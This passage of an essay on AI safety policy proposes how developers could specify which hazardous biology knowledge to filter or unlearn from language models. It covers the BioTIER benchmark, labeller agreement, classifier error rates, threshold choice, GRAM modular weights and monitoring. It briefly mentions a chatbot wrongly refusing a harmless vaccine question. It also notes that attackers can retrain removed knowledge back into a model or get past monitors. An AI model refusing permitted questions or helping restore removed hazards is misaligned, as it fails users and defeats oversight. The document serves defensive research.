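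RAND's working paper proposes a way to decide how much to disclose. Researchers assess possible information hazards before, during and at the end of a project. They score probability and impact on five-point scales, and an independent group reviews their judgement. A team may publish its findings without the sensitive methods or data. RAND designed this process for its own biosecurity research and tried it on existing projects. A developer could use a similar review to decide which parts of a boundary to publish, though nobody seems to have tested whether different reviewers would reach the same decision.

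Outsiders who report a gap in a boundary also risk spreading the hazard, because the clearest proof of the gap is the dangerous text that the developer missed. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who discover a weakness in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard. By the same reasoning, someone who found a gap in a forget set could privately tell the developer what kind of text was missing, without collecting examples.

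Complaints about lost knowledge are safer to make in public. If a chatbot refuses a student's question about flu vaccines, the student can post the question, and anyone can see that it is harmless. But if the developer has removed the knowledge, the chatbot may give a wrong answer instead of refusing, and the student can't easily tell a deliberate gap from an ordinary mistake.

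## What would a workable forget set specification contain?

A workable specification would let two people classify the same document the same way without consulting each other, and let anyone who disagrees see the reason for the classification. No developer seems to have published one for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment needs carefully defined boundaries, but they set that problem aside and used WMDP as their target.

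The closest thing to a specification so far is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a refusal test that sorts 542 biology questions into three sets. Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 questions on the narrowest and most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to answer for general users. Biomedical DURC has 149 questions, which a model should answer only for verified researchers. Related Biology has 144 questions that a model should never refuse, including some "close-to-boundary" questions that ask for harmless or widely known facts about a risky topic.

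Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand, and each question needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. Each is labelled with its topic, the type of agent and the apparent skill of the person asking. Some questions name no agent, so a model can't pass by matching keywords.

Marshall and colleagues also want developers to exclude the most dangerous set of questions from training data, but someone would still have to decide which texts answer them. The consensus rule presumably required changing or dropping questions that divided the specialists, but those questions would have been the best guide to where the boundary is unclear.

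### The parts, and the failure each would prevent

Stage magic is a good harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because magicians want to keep their methods secret. Suppose a developer wants a model to know about magic shows but not how the tricks work. One entry in the specification covers the Vanishing Lamp, an invented trick in which an angled mirror hides a lamp on a table.

| Part | For the Vanishing Lamp | Failure it would prevent | Tried so far? |
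|---|---|---|---|
| Entry with a reason | "Where the mirror goes", because knowing this spoils the show | Labellers remove a whole topic and nobody can dispute why | In secrecy guides, not in published forget sets |
| Paired examples | Inside: a stagehand's account of the mirror. Outside: a review of the show | The filter removes text for its vocabulary | Yes, for refusals and for training classifiers |
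| Borderline retain set | Physics lessons on reflection, stage lighting manuals | Removal damages the neighbouring subjects | Yes, on small harmless subjects |
| Rule for doubtful cases | Keep a page unless it gives the mirror's position | Every labeller guesses differently | Yes, with opposite defaults |
| Agreement test | Several people label the same pages separately | One unclear entry causes millions of bad labels | For research review, not for forget sets |
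| Combination test | Can the model work out the trick from a plan of the table and a lesson on mirrors? | Permitted pieces add up to the method | In small experiments |
| Expiry date | 1 January 2029, or when the inventor publishes the method | The model stays ignorant of common knowledge | In secrecy guides only |
| Route of appeal | A set designer asks for a page on mirrors back | Outsiders notice a mistake and can't correct it | For insiders in the secrecy system |

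The paired examples may matter more than the wording of the entry. Anthropic's filtering experiments raised the possibility that a classifier learns something from labelled examples that a written rule leaves out. The two texts in a pair should therefore differ only in whether they contain the knowledge to be removed. A stagehand's memoir and a newspaper review also differ in style, length and author, so a classifier could separate them without learning anything about mirrors. A better pair would be the memoir with and without its paragraph on the mirror.

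A borderline retain set is easier to use with filtering, which leaves those texts in the training data. A developer who uses unlearning would have to check that the set doesn't restore the removed knowledge, a problem Li and colleagues encountered, and might have to accept a smaller set.

The rule for doubtful cases can differ between entries. If a secret appears in only a few places, removing every doubtful page might keep it out of the model. If thousands of pages describe it, removing the doubtful ones would remove permitted knowledge and probably still not keep the secret out.

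For the combination test, the developer would give the finished model only permitted material and ask it to work out the forbidden item. The developer would need to repeat the test for each new model, with search switched on if users will have it. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related benchmark of whether AI agents notice risks in biological research. According to Marshall and colleagues, the benchmark contains 61 routine tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. It measures whether an agent spots the hazard, but not whether it can assemble one from permitted pieces.

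### Testing whether labellers agree

Readers can disagree about an entry that looks precise to the person who wrote it. Nobody seems to have compared how whole committees assess dual-use research, but Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) compared individual reviewers in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They asked 18 people with experience of such reviews to assess up to four student projects, including bacteria that make psilocybin and a fungus altered to kill cockroaches.

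Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. On some projects, their ratings of overall risk covered four of the five points on the scale, and they disagreed substantially about what the students should do. When shown the official definition of dual-use research of concern, they also gave estimates from 3% to 100% for how much current synthetic biology could qualify.

None of the projects involved a listed agent, and they were selected through a pilot survey because they raised enough concern to deserve review. The experts would probably have agreed more about routine work. The experts also worked alone, as labellers usually do, whereas American universities review such projects in committees. The study is therefore a better guide to labelling forget sets than to committee review.

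Raw agreement is a misleading measure when most pages are harmless. Suppose two labellers each mark 10% of pages as hazardous. Even if they picked those pages at random, they would agree on 82% of all pages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two labellers agree on 95% of pages, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72.

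*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.74 for three experts who sorted AI output into harmful, potentially harmful and safe. The experts had first labelled 50 samples separately, then discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. Discussion makes a team consistent, but a second team with only the written rule might label differently, because the rule may leave out some of what the first team learned. The people who test a specification should therefore not have helped write it, and entries with a low kappa should be rewritten.

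The test pages also need labels from people instead of from the filter. *DETER* used one classifier to select its training data and define some of its test pages, and acknowledges that the two may share blind spots.

### Why most of what a filter removes may be harmless

Even if everyone agrees exactly where the boundary is, a classifier has to find a small number of documents among hundreds of millions. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 400 million documents, and 0.1% of them count as hazardous because they explain how a trick works. The classifier catches 95% of these.

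| | Wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents | Wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 3,996,000 | 399,600 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hazardous share of what it removes | about 9% | about 49% |

As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, even a 1% error rate produces mostly false alarms when the target is rare. In general,

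$$\text{hazardous share of removals} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of all documents that are hazardous, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. For half of the removed documents to be hazardous, f has to be about as small as p.

Real filters run into the same problem. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of 975 documents that a general safety classifier had placed in its most severe class. Only 2.7% were actually severe, and 61% were benign. Safety data sheets and source code were typical mistakes. The project used the classifier to decide where to add commentary to training text, so mistakes did little harm, but a filter would have discarded the benign documents.

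The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents, or roughly 34.5 million. If 0.1% of all the documents were hazardous, only 1.2% of those removed would be hazardous, even if the filter caught every hazardous one. O'Brien and colleagues measured a corresponding figure of 44% on labelled documents, but this is a poor guide to the open web because more than a third of the labelled documents were hazardous.

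Missed documents are even harder to count. In the example, 20,000 hazardous documents are hidden among the roughly 396 million that the filter keeps, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 kept documents chosen at random would have a 60% chance of finding no hazardous ones. The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* covered only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of misses. Reviewers would do better to search where misses are likely, such as among documents that scored just below the cutoff.

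People can't check all 4.4 million discarded documents either. At one minute each, that would take about 73,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person.

### Where to set the threshold

A stricter test for removal usually lets more hazardous documents through. Suppose the stricter test wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents instead of 1%, but catches only 80% of hazardous ones instead of 95%. The developer keeps about 3.6 million more harmless documents but leaves 80,000 hazardous ones in the training data instead of 20,000. The looser test therefore removes about 60 more harmless documents for each additional hazardous one it catches.

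Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each mistake is. If q is the probability that a document is hazardous, removing it makes sense when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

C_wrong is the damage done by removing a harmless document, and C_miss is the damage done by keeping a hazardous one. If C_miss is 60 times C_wrong, the developer should remove any document with more than a 1.6% chance of being hazardous. The cutoff of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* would imply a ratio of about 94, if the classifier's probabilities were accurate for web pages. That is doubtful, because about a third of the classifier's training examples were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cutoff by how much it removed, not by comparing the two kinds of damage.

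The formula also weights every document equally, which is wrong for both kinds of mistake. Losing a random 1% of a huge training set would hardly matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed 9.30% of its pretraining data by using keywords to filter out text about AI, and its models did about as well as the others on general tests. From similar results, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much.

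As with RMU, general tests can miss losses near the boundary, where false flags cluster. Suppose 10 million of the 400 million documents concern theatre and optics, and three quarters of the false flags fall on them. A 1% false flag rate would then remove 30% of the documents on those subjects, and a 0.1% rate would remove 3%.

Missed documents are uneven in the opposite way. If the 20,000 that remain all repeat the position of the mirror, the model will probably learn it, and the four million harmless documents will have been removed for nothing. If they are scattered over thousands of tricks, many of those tricks may stay secret.

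The practical way to choose a threshold is to train small models at several thresholds and measure their knowledge of both the target material and neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues did this for Anthropic's filter and plotted the two against each other. Overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, so they used those subjects to choose between filters. A specification should name such neighbouring tests in advance, along with the largest loss the developer will accept on each. Otherwise the developer can pick whichever threshold makes the averages look best.

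### Access for vetted users

Choosing a threshold is hardest when everyone has to use the same model. If set designers and optics teachers can prove who they are and use a version with nothing removed, each wrong removal from the public version does less harm, and a lower cutoff becomes easier to justify. BioTIER's middle set depends on this kind of arrangement, and the Biosecurity Data Levels apply a similar idea to datasets. Students without such access would still use the public version, so that version has to keep its borderline retain set.

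Training a separate model for each group is the simplest way to provide this, but also the most expensive. Rathi and Radford favour the cheaper option of training the missing material back into a filtered model, which they think would still be costly for an attacker.

A third possibility is to put the dual-use material in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this because their filtered models could still use information in the prompt. The database could also make appeals and expiry dates practical. If the set designer wins the appeal, or the inventor publishes the trick, the developer could make the page available to everyone the next day and restore it to the weights in the next training run. The database works only while the developer hosts the model, and nobody seems to have tested it as a remedy for wrongly removed text.

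### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Developers may also be able to keep hazardous knowledge in a part of the model that they can switch off. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved an earlier technique of this kind, called gradient routing. They reserved a small part of each layer for the subject they wanted to remove. During training, text labelled as belonging to that subject could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set those weights to zero.

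One experiment tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The model ended up knowing less biology than one trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, but more about the other three subjects. Restoring its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. The method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

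The method also tolerates missed labels. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The reserved weights had apparently absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish because they already handled Spanish. For a specification, this would make the 20,000 missed documents less alarming. But the models were very small, and telling Spanish from English is much easier than telling hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

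Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects in one model. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E_1 is the general part of the layer, which is always on. E_2 to E_5 are the modules, and m_i is 1 if E_i is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the general part and the virology module make the prediction together. This training always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only some of the time.

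In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. With four switches, one training run gives 2⁴, or 16, configurations. The researchers compared five of these with separately filtered models and found that the configurations were about equally good at keeping and losing knowledge and used a fifth of the training compute.

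A simpler method, which adds small adapters to a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in that comparison. GRAM did better when several modules were on at once, and also when half of the training data had no labels. In the latter case, GRAM with its modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. However, the missing labels were a random half, and real labelling errors cluster in borderline cases. Roland and colleagues list errors of that kind as an open question.

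They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, switching off a module put them further behind an ordinary model of the same size, but the larger models still retained more knowledge of the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and this experiment tested only the configuration that keeps virology.

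There is less evidence on how well the separation holds up against attackers. The researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million. They measured how well the models predict text but didn't test whether anyone could use them to carry out tasks, and they don't know how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

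Like a filter, GRAM relies on labels to set the boundary. In these tests the labels came largely from each paper's archive or category, so each module held a whole subject. A developer who later decided that only a tenth of virology was hazardous couldn't switch off just that tenth. To make that possible, the modules would have to match the entries of a specification from the start of training, and some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any module to hold it separately.

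### Who would write it, and who could change it

Each group that could write the specification has a limitation. Developers know their training data and will have to apply the boundary, but they also stand to lose from a strict one. Government specialists know more about weapons, but they can't explain everything they know. Outside experts can be independent of both, but they depend on others for access to the model and the data.

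It would be reasonable for outside experts to write the entries, government specialists to check for gaps, and the developer to turn the entries into labels and report the error rates. Someone other than the developer should hear appeals. This is a proposal, but parts of it have precedents. SecureBio wrote BioTIER and offers it to developers for testing models before release, and US nuclear officials gave Anthropic a list of indicators for its classifier.

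*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, includes sample wording for a company that has consulted a panel. In the example, eight independent experts set danger thresholds over three rounds of a Delphi process, in which experts give their judgements, see how the group answered and revise them. A similar panel could settle disputed entries. Reviewers in the study by Greene and colleagues disagreed widely, so the panel should publish its members' disagreements as well as its decisions. Otherwise, readers could not tell that another panel might draw a very different boundary.

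Marshall and colleagues want developers to share one boundary, because an attacker can combine answers from several models if each developer's removal leaves different gaps. But a gap shared by every model would be worse, and the field's dependence on WMDP shows how easily that could happen. Both risks would be lower if developers shared the entries and could each add their own.

Existing frameworks mostly set capability thresholds for when a model needs safeguards, rather than specifying which knowledge it should lack. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Obligations for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act took effect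 in August 2025 and put pressure on developers to standardise how they analyse risk. Neither the companies' frameworks nor the Act appears to require a written forget set.

### The case for monitoring and access control instead

A developer that hosts its own model could leave the knowledge in, check who is using the model and monitor what they ask. That avoids collateral loss, and a mistaken block is easier to reverse than a mistaken removal. Removal also does little if the model can find the missing knowledge on the web or work it out. The title of one online discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the same doubt about removable weights. Barez and colleagues add that unlearning can interfere with a model's other safety measures.

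A monitor, however, fails completely whenever someone gets past it, because the model still has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that never learned something is unlikely to help with it even after a user has bypassed every other safeguard. They also think that a model's access to search weakens the case for removal less than it seems to, since a person could use the same search tool without the model. This argument is weaker for a capable model, which can find and explain papers that a novice would not understand.

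For hosted models, monitoring and vetted access seem the better first choice, with removal reserved for a short list of entries that almost no legitimate user needs. Monitoring still requires a specification, because a monitor also has to separate permitted questions from dangerous ones, and it could use most of the same entries, paired examples and agreement tests. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor its use or revoke access, so only the boundary applied before release still has any effect.
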